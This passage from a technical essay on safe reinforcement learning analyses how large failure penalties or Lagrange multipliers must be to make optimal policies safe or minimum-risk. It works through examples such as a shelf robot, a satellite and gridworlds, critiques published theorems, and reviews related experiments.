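The per-step penalty C and the one-off penalty p look different but lead to the same bound. A reward of −C at every step for ever is worth −C/(1 − γ) when the failure occurs, so it corresponds to p = C/(1 − γ). If every reward outside the viable set equals r_max and every reward inside equals r_min, then V_in = r_min/(1 − γ), and the formula for p* reduces to

p* = C₀/(1 − γ) + r_max,

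where C₀ is the bound on C with H = T_f + 1. The extra r_max appears because Massiani and colleagues let the failure state pay its ordinary reward once before the process ends.

Both versions assume that the agent earns nothing more after failing. Suppose instead that someone repairs the van immediately and it carries on earning. An unsafe policy could then earn r_max at every step and pay p only once, H steps after its mistake, so the penalty must exceed

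(r_max − r_min) / ((1 − γ)γᴴ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the threshold is 110.6 instead of 10.6. Ending the episode had provided most of the deterrent, because the agent lost up to 100 in future reward. Massiani and colleagues note that the threshold must rise when the episode continues after failure, but they don't calculate by how much.

When rewards are negative, an agent can do better by ending the episode early, and the formula for p* can give too small a penalty to prevent this. Suppose an agent loses 0.5 per step while it stays viable, loses 1 for leaving the viable set and 1 for each step outside it, and can either crash at once or delay the crash by up to ten steps. With γ = 0.9 and T_f = 10, staying viable forever is worth −5 and crashing at once without a penalty is worth −1.9, so the agent crashes. The formula gives about −6.9, which wrongly suggests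 that no penalty is needed.

The error is in the bound on V_out, which assumes that delaying failure as long as possible is the best option outside. When R is negative, this is guaranteed only if p is at least γ|R|/(1 − γ), which is 9 in this example. A finite threshold still exists, but the designer must use the larger of this value and the one derived from the bound. The version with −C at every step avoids the problem because failure doesn't end the losses.

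### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues work out one example exactly, in continuous time. A robot drives along a shelf of length L at speed v. If it crosses the edge at position 0, it falls for a time T_f and breaks when it hits the ground. It earns reward at a rate of −1 on the shelf, 0 once it reaches the far end and +1 while falling. The weight of a reward at time t is e^(−t/τ), so a small τ means a short-sighted agent. (The corresponding discount factor is γ = e^(−1/τ).)

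Take L = 1, v = 0.2, τ = 1 and T_f = 1. The temptation to fall is greatest at the edge. From there, driving to the far end takes 5 time units and has a return of −(1 − e⁻⁵), or about −0.993. Falling earns 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.632, followed by a penalty worth p·e⁻¹. Falling is worse if

p > (0.632 + 0.993)·e ≈ 4.42.

This agrees with the general threshold, which in continuous time is

p* = (Rτ − V_in)·e^(T_f/τ) − Rτ.

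In this example no smaller penalty keeps the robot on the shelf from every starting point.

The penalty threshold grows exponentially with the duration of the fall, even though the damage is the same. If the fall takes 3 time units instead of 1, the threshold is about 39, and if it takes 5, it is about 295.

As τ increases, the threshold falls from about 59 at τ = 0.2 to about 4.2 near τ = 1.5, then rises slowly towards 6. It is high at τ = 0.2 because the agent hardly takes the crash into account. A more far-sighted agent gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the losses on the long drive to safety. So if staying safe incurs losses, making the agent more far-sighted can increase the penalty it needs.

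Penalising the mistake earlier helps in every case. If the penalty applies when the robot crosses the edge, before it falls, the threshold is only 0.632 + 0.993, or about 1.63. Massiani and colleagues generally advise designers to penalise the first of two states on the same path to failure. *Viability of Future Actions* allows any cost signal whose expected total is positive exactly when a policy is unsafe, so the designer can apply a penalty before the failure itself. The earlier signal must be accurate, however. In the van example, penalising every speed above 3 within 8 cells of the wall would also rule out speed 4, which is safe.

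### How the reward design changes the penalty

A second example, a simplified satellite, shows how much the penalty depends on where the designer places rewards. The state is the satellite's distance from the planet and its radial speed, and a thruster pushes the satellite inwards or outwards. The satellite fails if its distance drops to 1 (a crash) or reaches 15 (out of radio range). Its task is to hover at distance 10. Massiani and colleagues divide the state space into a grid of 401 by 301 points, use one-second steps with γ = 0.6, and compute the value of every grid point numerically. With this γ, a reward ten steps away keeps only 0.6% of its value.

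Their simplest design gives a reward of 1 for hovering at the target and 0 everywhere else. A satellite in a lost state never earns any reward, since it is bound to fail and can't hover at the target indefinitely. Any positive penalty is enough. The designer could even omit the penalty, because the satellite can reach the target from every viable state and so can always earn reward by staying safe.

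Such sparse rewards are hard to learn from, so designers usually add rewards that guide the agent. One alternative gives a reward of 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, whatever the speed. The satellite then earns reward even when it passes through this band too fast to avoid failure. As a result, some lost states have a higher value than some viable ones, and the penalty has to reach 111 before the value function is safe everywhere, even though no single reward exceeds 1.

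Another design discourages fast movement and thruster use. At each step, the satellite loses the square of its thrust, plus 1 if its radial speed is 2 or more. Here the incentive to fail arises inside the viable set, because a fast satellite that could still save itself would take losses over several steps of braking, while failure would end them. This design needs a penalty of 136 to make the best policy safe.

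Rewards outside the viable set and losses inside it both increase the required penalty. Adding rewards inside the set or losses outside it never increases the required penalty, but can change which safe policy is best. A designer rarely knows exactly where the viable set ends, but often knows some states that are clearly inside it and can put guiding rewards there.

If there is no task, so that every reward is zero, any positive penalty p is large enough. Viable states then have value 0 and all others have negative values. The designer can therefore identify the viable set from the value function and use it, for instance, to override a controller that is about to leave the set.

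### When failure can be postponed without limit

The theorems require a single upper bound on the time to failure that holds for every lost state. In a finite deterministic process, this bound always exists. A path through lost states can't visit the same state twice, because the agent could then repeat the loop forever and never fail. The time to failure is therefore at most the number of lost states.

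With infinitely many states, every lost state can lead to failure in finite time and yet no finite penalty may be enough. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for reward 0, or enter a corridor of any length n that it chooses, earn 1 for each of n steps and then fail. With γ = 0.9, entering the corridor has a return of

10 − (10 + p)·0.9ⁿ.

A corridor of 44 steps makes this positive for p = 1,000, and 110 steps are enough for p = 1,000,000. For any fixed penalty, a long enough corridor lets the agent delay it until discounting makes it too small to deter the agent.

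Ordinary physical models can have the same problem. Engineers usually assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz, which means that the rate of change differs between two states by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. As a result, trajectories that start very close together stay close for a long time. If a trajectory starting on the edge of the viable set never fails, one starting just outside the set can take arbitrarily long to fail.

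In a simple model of a balancing robot, the lean x changes at the rate x + u, where the control u lies between −1 and 1, and the robot falls when |x| reaches 2. The viable set runs from −1 to 1. If the robot leans to 1 + ε and then corrects with full force, u = −1, the excess over 1 grows as εeᵗ and the robot falls after ln(1/ε) time units. That is 4.6 time units for ε = 0.01 and 13.8 for ε = 0.000001.

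Now let the reward rate equal x, so that leaning earns reward, and let τ = 0.5. The best safe policy from x = 1 is to stay there. Compared with staying, being at 1 + ε earns an extra ε − ε² before the fall, while the lost reward and penalty from the fall total (0.5 + p)ε². Leaning slightly too far is therefore better than staying whenever ε is less than 1/(1.5 + p), which is about 0.001 when p = 1,000. This is the √a problem from the previous section, since the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the penalised cost. Greater far-sightedness can remove this incentive. With τ = 2, the same manoeuvre loses reward even without a penalty.

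Massiani and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and argue that Lipschitz models are wrong near the edge of the viable set. In the inverted pendulum, a standard model of walking, some states lead to a fall only after infinitely many steps. But in numerical studies of this and similar models, a walker that can avoid falling can always stop within two steps. Massiani and colleagues also cite a model of honeybee landings in which touchdown takes infinitely long, whereas real bees land in finite time because they extend their legs before reaching the surface.

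This is a reasonable defence for real machines, which don't stay balanced at an unstable point for long. It is less convincing for an agent trained in a simulator, because the agent optimises for the simulated dynamics, including their unrealistic parts. For example, the satellite's continuous dynamics violate the assumption, and the time to failure is bounded only because of the grid. A finer grid could contain lost states closer to the edge of the viable set, from which failure takes longer, and this would raise p*.

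Discrete time steps alone don't solve the problem, because a lean that doubles at each step behaves the same way. So for robots with continuous states, the H in Thomas, Luo and Ma's bound is an assumption about the robot that someone has to justify.

### Experiments with the bound

Thomas, Luo and Ma used their bound in an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). It alternates between acting in the environment, fitting several neural networks that predict the next state, and training a policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% predicted experience. Each run of predictions starts from a state the agent has visited and lasts only H steps, because prediction errors accumulate over longer runs. After each episode, the algorithm recalculates C from the bound, using the lowest and highest rewards so far. Their theory also covers imperfect models, as long as the set of predicted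 next states always includes the true one.

SMBPO was tested on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward, minus a small amount for large actions. The hopper, the ant and the humanoid fail when they fall over, and the half-cheetah fails when its head touches the ground. All experiments used γ = 0.99, H = 10 and five random seeds per algorithm. An earlier choice of H = 5 had worked slightly less well.

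The standard versions of some of these tasks give a constant "alive bonus" for every step without a failure. The experimenters removed this bonus because it already encodes safety. It is exactly equivalent to a one-off penalty for failing. A bonus of b per step until failure at step t has a discounted total of b/(1 − γ) − γᵗ·b/(1 − γ), which is a constant minus the discounted value of a penalty of b/(1 − γ) at step t. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 100.

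The comparison covered six other methods. One was the same algorithm with C = 0, and another added the alive bonus back, which makes it a penalty method too. The remaining four learned without a model of the dynamics. One of these handed control to a recovery policy when it predicted danger, one adjusted a penalty weight, one filtered out risky actions, and one penalised the reward using a learned estimate of risk.

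Thomas, Luo and Ma counted every failure during training and plotted the return against the total number of failures so far. SMBPO's returns were similar to or better than those of the four model-free methods, with a fraction of the failures. The version of SMBPO with C = 0 learned about as quickly as the full version but failed more often. This second comparison is more informative, because the model-free methods differ from SMBPO in having no model as well as in how they treat failure. It supports using a penalty but doesn't test the theorem, which is about the optimal policy and doesn't limit the number of failures during training.

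Another of their experiments fixed C at several values by hand. Larger values led to substantially fewer failures and slower growth in reward. In theory, all penalties above the threshold have the same optimum, so any difference in results between two such penalties must come from the learning process.

Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, used the same bound without a dynamics model. Their method, SORL, also scales the ordinary rewards by a learned estimate of the risk of failure. One baseline added only the bound's failure penalty to a standard algorithm. Across seven simulated robot tasks, they report that SORL had fewer failures than all its competitors on most tasks, with similar or higher returns. A penalty large enough to make the optimal policy safe can therefore still leave avoidable failures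 during training. They used H = 10 for all seven tasks, which range from a running robot to a hand that must not crush an egg. This suggests that they chose H as a setting and didn't measure it.

A more recent approach separates the failure penalty from the task reward. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety filter that replaces a proposed action with the nearest one it predicts to be viable. The filter is trained in a model of the dynamics. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that avoids both failure and regions where the model is unreliable, and a one-off penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for entering either. If it enters one after t steps, the return is (1 − 2γᵗ)/(1 − γ), which increases the longer it avoids both. A small extra term discourages unnecessary restrictions on actions. A separate policy then maximises the task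 reward through the filter, so the penalty does not have to be large enough to outweigh the task reward.

Eisele and colleagues tested their method on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal and on a two-legged walker, with ten seeds each. Starting from an initial dataset, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than its three competitors, including an established penalty-adjusting method. On the cart, it had at most one failure per seed. A competitor with no safety mechanism earned higher returns on both tasks. They didn't compare their method with SMBPO, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating safety from the task and how much from a better model.

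## Random dynamics, where some risk of failure cannot be avoided

A van on an icy road can skid into a wall even if the driver does everything right. With random dynamics, there may be no viable states, because no choice of actions avoids failure for certain. A budget of zero then rules out every policy, so no penalty can make the maximiser safe. A large penalty still selects the policy least likely to fail, however much reward that policy gives up.

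### From zero risk to least risk

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action A earns 10 and fails with probability 0.10. Action B earns 5 and fails with probability 0.09. With a failure penalty p, A's expected score is 10 − 0.10p and B's is 5 − 0.09p, so B scores higher only if 0.01p > 5, or p > 500. The penalty must therefore exceed 50 times the largest reward to reduce the risk of failure by one percentage point.

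In general, let π₀ be a policy with the lowest possible risk u₀ and, among such policies, the highest reward return. It outscores a riskier policy π with risk u exactly when

p > (J_R(π) − J_R(π₀)) / (u − u₀).

The required penalty therefore scales with the difference in reward divided by the difference in risk. In a finite process, some finite p is always large enough. This follows from the gap condition when costs are measured from the lowest achievable risk instead of zero.

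If we add an action that earns nothing and fails with probability 0.0899, it beats B once p exceeds 5/0.0001 = 50,000. The agent then gives up all its reward to reduce its risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, which few designers would want. When a zero-risk policy exists, setting p above the threshold does not make the optimal policy worse. When some risk is unavoidable, p works as an exchange rate between reward and risk, and "large enough" means that no amount of reward can justify any extra risk. A designer who thinks a failure is as bad as losing 1,000 units of reward should set p = 1,000 and accept action B.

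A minimum-risk policy meets any risk budget that some policy can meet. If the budget is lower than u₀, no policy is safe, however large the penalty.

Discounting can also make a large penalty favour a policy that is more likely to fail. With γ = 0.95, a policy that is certain to crash at step 100 has a discounted risk of about 0.006, as computed earlier. A policy that crashes immediately with probability 1%, and otherwise never, has a discounted risk of 0.01. A large discounted penalty therefore favours the certain crash, and raising the penalty strengthens that preference. This can't happen when some policy has zero risk, since zero is the lowest value with or without discounting. Removing the discount doesn't always help. If every policy has at least a 0.1% chance of failing at every step for ever, they all eventually fail with probability 1, so their undiscounted risks are equal. Comparing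 undiscounted risks makes most sense when episodes end.

### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) looks for a penalty that works in such episodes for every task reward. It uses a stochastic shortest path problem, an undiscounted process in which the agent acts until it reaches an absorbing state, which it never leaves. Some absorbing states are goals and others are unsafe. The paper considers only deterministic policies that are "proper", meaning certain to reach an absorbing state eventually.

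They call a policy safe if, from every starting state, no proper policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state. Such a policy may still fail 9% of the time, so it is not safe in the sense used so far, and "minimum-risk" is a clearer name.

Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment:

- The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps to an absorbing state, over all starting states and proper policies.
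- The *controllability*, written K here, measures how much the choice of policy affects the risk. For each pair of different policies, take the largest difference in their failure probabilities from any one state. K is the smallest of these numbers over all pairs.

With task rewards between r_min and r_max, the "Minmax penalty", written as a positive amount, is

p_M = max{ −r_min, (r_max − r_min)·D/K }.

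An agent that enters an unsafe state receives −p instead of the usual reward. According to the theorem, for all task rewards in the range, every optimal policy is minimum-risk if p is larger than p_M, and the optimal policy is not minimum-risk if p is smaller than p_M.

The formula has the same form as the ratio above. The numerator is an upper bound on the extra reward a riskier policy can gain, and K is meant to be a lower bound on the extra risk it takes. If A and B give their reward first and the possible failure comes one step later, then D = 2, K = 0.01 and the rewards lie between 0 and 10. The formula then gives p_M = 2,000, which is more than the 500 needed.

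The paper's main illustration is a chain walk with four states. From the start, one action leads towards the goal through a middle state, and the other leads straight to an unsafe state. With probability q, each action has the other's effect. Whatever the agent does in the middle state, it stays there with probability q and otherwise reaches the goal. Every step has a reward of −1 until the episode ends. With q = 0, reaching the goal takes two steps and gives a return of −2, so an agent that loses only 1 for entering the unsafe state goes there instead. A penalty above 2 prevents this. Since D = 2 and K = 1, the formula also gives 2.

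### Which parts of the theorem hold

The first claim is nearly right. Suppose an optimal policy is riskier somewhere than a minimum-risk one, and compare the two from the state where their risks differ most. Without the penalty, each policy's return lies between r_min·D and r_max·D (the range has to include zero, the reward for staying in an absorbing state), so the riskier policy gains at most (r_max − r_min)·D in reward. Its extra expected penalty is at least pK, which exceeds that gain when p > p_M, so it can't be optimal.

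This argument requires K > 0, but K as defined is often zero. It is a minimum over all pairs of different policies, so it is zero whenever two of them have equal risk from every state. This happens in a grid with two equally safe routes to the goal. It also happens in the chain walk, because two policies can differ only in the middle state, where actions have no effect. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this problem by treating only two policies as "relevant". They also write that a deterministic task has K = 1, which is false for the grid with two routes.

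We can fix this by taking the minimum only over pairs of policies whose risks differ when starting from at least one state. In a finite process, this minimum is positive whenever any risks differ, and in a deterministic process it equals 1. The proof then works unchanged because it only compares a minimum-risk policy with a riskier one.

The penalty must also be the same for every unsafe state, although the theorem allows different penalties as long as each exceeds p_M. Suppose one action reaches unsafe state X with probability 0.1, another reaches unsafe state Y with probability 0.2, and both otherwise reach a goal worth 0. With rewards between −1 and 0, p_M is 10. If X has a penalty of 100 and Y a penalty of 20, the expected losses are 10 and 4, so the agent takes the second action, which is twice as likely to fail. The paper proposes an extension in which penalties reflect severity, so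 that hitting a baby counts for more than breaking a vase. An agent with these penalties minimises expected harm, which can mean failing more often.

The second claim is false. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe goal worth 0 and an unsafe goal worth −0.5, with rewards between −1 and 0. The agent chooses the safe goal because 0 is more than −0.5. But D = 1 and K = 1, so p_M = 1, and the theorem implies that the agent will choose the unsafe goal because the penalty of 0.5 is less than p_M. In the published proof, a step that uses the definition of controllability replaces a factor that is negative or zero with a positive one.

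A natural fallback is that for every penalty below p_M, *some* task reward in the range makes a riskier policy optimal. This is true of the one-step choice, because the safe goal could be worth −1. In general it fails too, and the chain walk shows by how much. Take q below ½ and let the rewards be anything between −1 and 0, even if they depend on the action. The riskier action gains most if the step to the middle state pays 0 under that action and −1 under the safer one, and every later step pays −1. Its advantage in reward is then (1 − q) + (1 − 2q)/(1 − q). Dividing by the difference in risk, 1 − 2q, gives the threshold that p must exceed to deter the riskier action for every task reward in the range:

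(1 − q)/(1 − 2q) + 1/(1 − q).

The formula gives 2/(1 − 2q) instead.

| Noise q | Controllability K | Minmax penalty p_M | Threshold for every task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 4.67 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 100 | 27.5 |

Noise makes the two actions more alike, which shrinks both the difference in risk and the most that the riskier action can gain in reward. That maximum gain falls from 2 at q = 0 to about 0.55 at q = 0.49, but the formula uses 2 throughout. As a result, at q = 0.25, a penalty of 3 makes the minimum-risk action optimal for every task reward in the range, even though it is below p_M. Nangue Tasse and colleagues similarly find that the smaller penalty 1/K is sufficient in the chain walk when q is close to ½, but they do not mention that this contradicts their theorem.

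The diameter D can make p_M even looser, because D also accounts for proper policies that no sensible agent would follow, such as one that pushes against a wall and makes progress only when it slips.

So the formula, with K repaired and one penalty for all unsafe states, gives a penalty that is large enough but not the smallest possible. A later workshop poster, *ROSARL*, by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), drops the claim that the formula is exact. It redefines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies minimum-risk regardless of the task rewards. It states without proof that diameter and controllability bound this penalty from both sides, and that estimating it accurately is NP-hard. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, by Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), emphasizes the algorithm, and its abstract does not mention diameter, controllability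 or a smallest penalty.

### Experiments with a learned penalty

Computing D and K exactly means evaluating every proper policy, so the 2023 paper replaces them with a rule that an agent can apply while it learns. The agent tracks its lowest and highest estimates of any state's value and uses the difference between them as the penalty. The paper leaves out K because K is 1 in deterministic environments. In random environments, accidental failures lower the value estimates of nearby states, which widens the difference and so raises the penalty.

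This feedback can stop while the penalty is still far too small. If the reward in the example of A and B comes first and the possible failure one step later, the highest value is 10 and the lowest, just after choosing A, is −0.1p. With accurate estimates, the penalty settles where p = 10 + 0.1p, at about 11. The agent then chooses A, because it would prefer B only if the penalty exceeded 500. Real estimates fluctuate and the rule keeps the highest and lowest, so the penalty may drift higher, but the rule does not tie it to the difference in risk between the available policies. The evidence for the rule therefore has to come from experiments.

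In a small gridworld, an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 per step. It must get around a wall and avoid a lava square next to its starting position. With probability 0.25, it slips and takes a random action instead of the one it chose. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents with fixed penalties from 0 to 5, averaging over 70 runs. Small penalties produced policies that ended episodes early in the lava. Large penalties produced safer policies that took longer to converge. A penalty learned by the agent balanced safety and convergence speed reasonably well. With slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the agent learned larger penalties as the noise increased, all roughly between 1.25 and 2.75. Failures also increased, which is unavoidable when an agent starts beside the lava and slips half the time.

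The harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A simple robot drives to a goal among hazards, and in the version tested, any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. The experiment added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with plain TRPO and two constrained methods with a cost limit of 0. Each method had ten runs, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The three baselines earned high returns but kept colliding. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns.

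The comparison shows that a larger penalty helps, but it is weaker evidence about this particular rule. Plain TRPO loses only 1 for a collision in a task where it can earn several times that, and no baseline uses a larger fixed penalty. A repeat with a cost limit of 25 for the constrained methods is even less informative, because episodes end at the first collision and so can never reach the limit.

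In a third task, with one large hazard and five runs per setting, slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 made little difference to failures or returns. The method did worse on the original Safety Gym task, where hitting a hazard doesn't end the episode and the agent incurs the penalty at every step inside a hazard. The agent still had fewer violations than the baselines, but it struggled to earn reward. The theory doesn't apply to this task because its unsafe states aren't absorbing.

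### Dead ends in planning

Researchers in automated planning have also studied unavoidable failure, in problems where an agent must reach a goal at the lowest total expense, such as time or fuel. (Planners call this expense "cost", but here it corresponds to negative reward, not to the safety cost.) A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. If every policy risks entering one, every policy has infinite expected expense, because a stuck agent accumulates expense forever. The usual objective of minimizing expected expense then gives no way to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

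A common remedy lets the agent give up in a dead end for a fixed price, which is a failure penalty under another name. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, show how this can reward failure. In their example, a safe route always reaches the goal at an expense of 20. A risky route reaches it with probability 0.4 at an expense of 25, and otherwise hits a dead end after spending only 5. If giving up costs 10, the risky route has an expected expense of

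0.4 · 25 + 0.6 · (5 + 10) = 19,

so the planner prefers it to the safe route. It is worse in both respects, since it fails more often and is more expensive when it succeeds. It wins because its failures are quick and cheap. Without the penalty, the risky route saves 7 on average for an extra risk of 0.6, so the price of giving up must exceed 7/0.6, or about 11.7, to reverse the choice.

The alternative is to treat failure as infinitely bad, by first minimising the risk of failure and then choosing the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that tie. Roche and colleagues describe two versions. S3P, which Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed in 2012, calculates expected cost over successful runs only. Min-Cost given Max-Prob, which Trevizan and Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed in 2017, includes all runs.

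S3P and Min-Cost given Max-Prob can select different policies. Suppose two policies both succeed half the time. The first has a cost of 10 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, while the second has costs of 8 and 9. S3P selects the second because its cost is lower on successful runs. Min-Cost given Max-Prob selects the first because its average cost over all runs is 5.5 instead of 8.5. In a finite process, a large enough failure penalty also selects the first, and raising the penalty further never makes the penalised objective equivalent to S3P, because that objective ranks policies of equal risk by their expected reward over all runs.

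Putting risk first avoids choosing a number, but it builds in the extreme trade-off from the three-action example. Roche and colleagues cite Freire and Delgado (2017), who show that planners that do this often discard highly efficient policies for negligible gains in safety.

Their own proposal lets an operator set a minimum probability of success, then minimises the expected cost of successful runs. They argue that in many missions the cost of a failed run has no operational value. If a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds did nothing to put out the fire. Adding a minimum success probability to the give-up penalty doesn't achieve this, because the planner can still exploit low-cost failures up to the permitted rate. If the penalty is very high, the planner minimises risk regardless of the minimum the operator set.

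This objective divides one expectation by another, so it isn't linear in the occupancy measure and no fixed penalty can express it. The best policy may even depend on the cost the agent has already incurred. In one of their examples, an agent can repeat a careful attempt that costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.1, or make a single reckless attempt that costs 1, succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a dead end. An agent that makes up to three careful attempts, then a reckless one if they all fail, succeeds about 71% of the time, at an average cost of 13.6 when it does. An agent that ignores its past costs and chooses between the two kinds of attempt with the same probabilities each time can succeed equally often, but its average cost when it succeeds is 14.7.

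## Cost budgets and Lagrange multipliers

When some risk of failure is unavoidable, a designer can set a positive budget d and accept any policy that stays within it. If there is slack, the slack condition gives a penalty weight that is large enough but usually larger than necessary. Lagrange multiplier theory gives the exact threshold and explains why a fixed penalty rarely selects the best safe policy.

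### The dual function

The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

It equals the penalised objective plus the constant λd, so both have the same maximisers for each λ. The dual function is the highest value of the Lagrangian at a given weight:

g(λ) = max over all policies π of L(π, λ).

We assume this maximum exists, as it does in any finite process. A safe policy has J_C(π) ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least J_R(π). Therefore g(λ) is at least V(d), the best reward return a policy can achieve within the budget.

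For a fixed policy, L is a straight line in λ with slope d − J_C(π). The line rises if the policy is strictly within budget and falls if the policy exceeds it. The dual function g is the upper envelope of these lines, so it is convex. Any λ that minimises g is an optimal multiplier λ*. If there are several, they form an interval.

### The exact threshold

Let π be a maximiser at weight λ, and let λ′ be any other weight. Since g(λ′) is at least L(π, λ′),

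g(λ′) ≥ g(λ) + (λ′ − λ)(d − J_C(π)).

Suppose λ is larger than every optimal multiplier, and let λ′ be an optimal one. Then g(λ′) < g(λ), so the product on the right is negative. Its first factor is negative, so d − J_C(π) is positive and every maximiser is strictly within budget. If λ is smaller than every optimal multiplier, the first factor is positive, so d − J_C(π) is negative and every maximiser exceeds the budget.

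Suppose the optimal multipliers form an interval and λ lies strictly inside it. Since g is flat there, the inequality holds on both sides of λ only if J_C(π) = d. The Lagrangian of π then equals its reward return, which must be at least V(d), so every maximiser is a best safe policy. In a finite process, such an interval exists only if some deterministic policy has a cost return of exactly d, so a designer can't rely on this. When there is only one optimal multiplier, safe and unsafe policies may both maximise the Lagrangian there.

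The proof uses only straight lines, so it also works for restricted classes of policies, such as deterministic ones. But it requires an optimal multiplier to exist. The earlier √a problem has none, because g(λ) = 1/(4λ) for large λ, so g approaches zero but never reaches a minimum.

### An upper bound from slack

If a policy π₀ has a cost return of at most d − ξ, then g(λ) is at least J_R(π₀) + λξ. This lower bound rises without limit, so g must have a minimum. At an optimal multiplier, g is no higher than at zero, where it equals R*, the highest reward return of any policy. Hence

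λ* ≤ (R* − J_R(π₀)) / ξ.

This is the same bound we get by comparing scores directly. The dual function can tighten it, because g(λ*) is no higher than g at any other weight, so g(λ′) can replace R* for any λ′. In the earlier example, where the bound was 12, π₀ had a reward return of 4 and slack of 0.5. If the designer solves the penalised problem at λ′ = 3 and finds g(3) = 6.5, the bound falls to (6.5 − 4)/0.5 = 5.

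*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) derives a bound of this kind and notes that a problem's structure often allows a tighter one. Algorithms that adjust λ use such bounds to limit the range they search.

### Strong duality

The lowest value of g is never below V(d), and strong duality means that the two are equal. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for bounded rewards and costs when there is slack, even if states and actions are continuous. Massiani and colleagues credit the result for finite processes to Altman's 1999 book. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman uses linear programs and shows that they have no duality gap under suitable conditions.

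V is concave even though J_R and J_C are neither concave nor convex in the action probabilities. This is because both are linear in the occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a convex set. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets, d₁ and d₂, the result is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's reward and cost returns are the averages of the original two policies' returns. It therefore stays within the average of the two budgets and earns the average of V(d₁) and V(d₂), so the best policy for that budget earns at least as much. The same argument works for any weighted average.

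A concave function lies below its tangent lines. Slack ensures that V has a tangent at d with a finite slope, which we can call λ. For every policy π,

J_R(π) ≤ V(J_C(π)) ≤ V(d) + λ(J_C(π) − d).

Rearranging gives L(π, λ) ≤ V(d) for every π, so g(λ) ≤ V(d). Since g(λ) is also at least V(d), the two are equal, and λ is an optimal multiplier. The optimal multiplier is thus the slope of V at d, which is the extra reward per unit of added budget for a small increase.

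The argument fails without mixtures. In the single-trip van problem, where driving fast has reward 1 and cost 1 and the budget is ½, the best safe reward is 0 if the van can't randomise. But g(λ) is the larger of 1 − λ/2 and λ/2, so its minimum is ½, at λ = 1. This leaves a gap of ½ between the minimum of g and the best safe reward, although the threshold for safety is still λ = 1.

Neural networks can't represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss can be made arbitrarily small if the network can approximate every policy closely enough. If the total error in the action probabilities is at most ε in every state, the total error in the occupancy measure (scaled to sum to 1) is at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 100ε, so the bound is useful only if the approximation is very good.

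Uncertain dynamics can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can take any value in a range and the policy must meet its constraint in the worst case. The gap is positive in general and vanishes when the range shrinks to a point. The averaging argument no longer applies because worst-case returns are not linear in a single occupancy measure.

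Strong duality, when it holds, guarantees only that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. Every best safe policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but other maximisers may be unsafe or earn less reward.

### An example with two actions

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can stay in a viable state or move to a failure state. Staying gives no reward or cost, while moving gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, both one step later. The discount factor is 0.1 and the budget is 0.01. If the agent chooses once and moves with probability θ, its reward and cost returns are both 0.1θ. The best safe choice is θ = 0.1, which uses the whole budget and gives a reward return of 0.01.

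The Lagrangian is

L = 0.1θ − λ(0.1θ − 0.01) = 0.1θ(1 − λ) + 0.01λ.

If λ is below 1, the only maximiser is θ = 1, which has ten times the permitted cost. If λ is above 1, the only maximiser is θ = 0, which has zero reward. At λ = 1, every θ gives the value 0.01, which is the minimum of g, so the optimal multiplier is 1 and strong duality holds. But most of these maximisers are unsafe, and only θ = 0.1 has the highest reward among the safe ones.

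Massiani and colleagues give the critical penalty as 10 instead of 1 because they apply the penalty one step after the reward. With γ = 0.1, discounting over that extra step makes the penalty ten times smaller. When rewards and costs are discounted in the same way, the multiplier is 1.

In any finite process whose best safe policy has to randomise, the optimal multiplier gives the actions that policy mixes equal penalised values, since otherwise the policy would not be optimal in the penalised problem. The agent then has no reason to prefer the right mixture of those actions over any other.

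Choosing λ slightly above the threshold is safe but gives up some reward. In a finite process, the maximiser π just above λ* also ties at λ*, so

V(d) − J_R(π) = λ*(d − J_C(π)).

The lost reward is therefore the unused budget times the Lagrange multiplier. In the example, the multiplier is 1 and the agent leaves the whole budget of 0.01 unused, so it loses a reward of 0.01.

If the designer can solve the penalised problem exactly, two solutions are enough to recover the best safe policy. One uses a weight just below λ* and has a cost return C₁ above the budget, while the other uses a weight just above λ* and has a cost return C₂ below it. Choosing the first policy at the start of a run with probability

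(d − C₂) / (C₁ − C₂)

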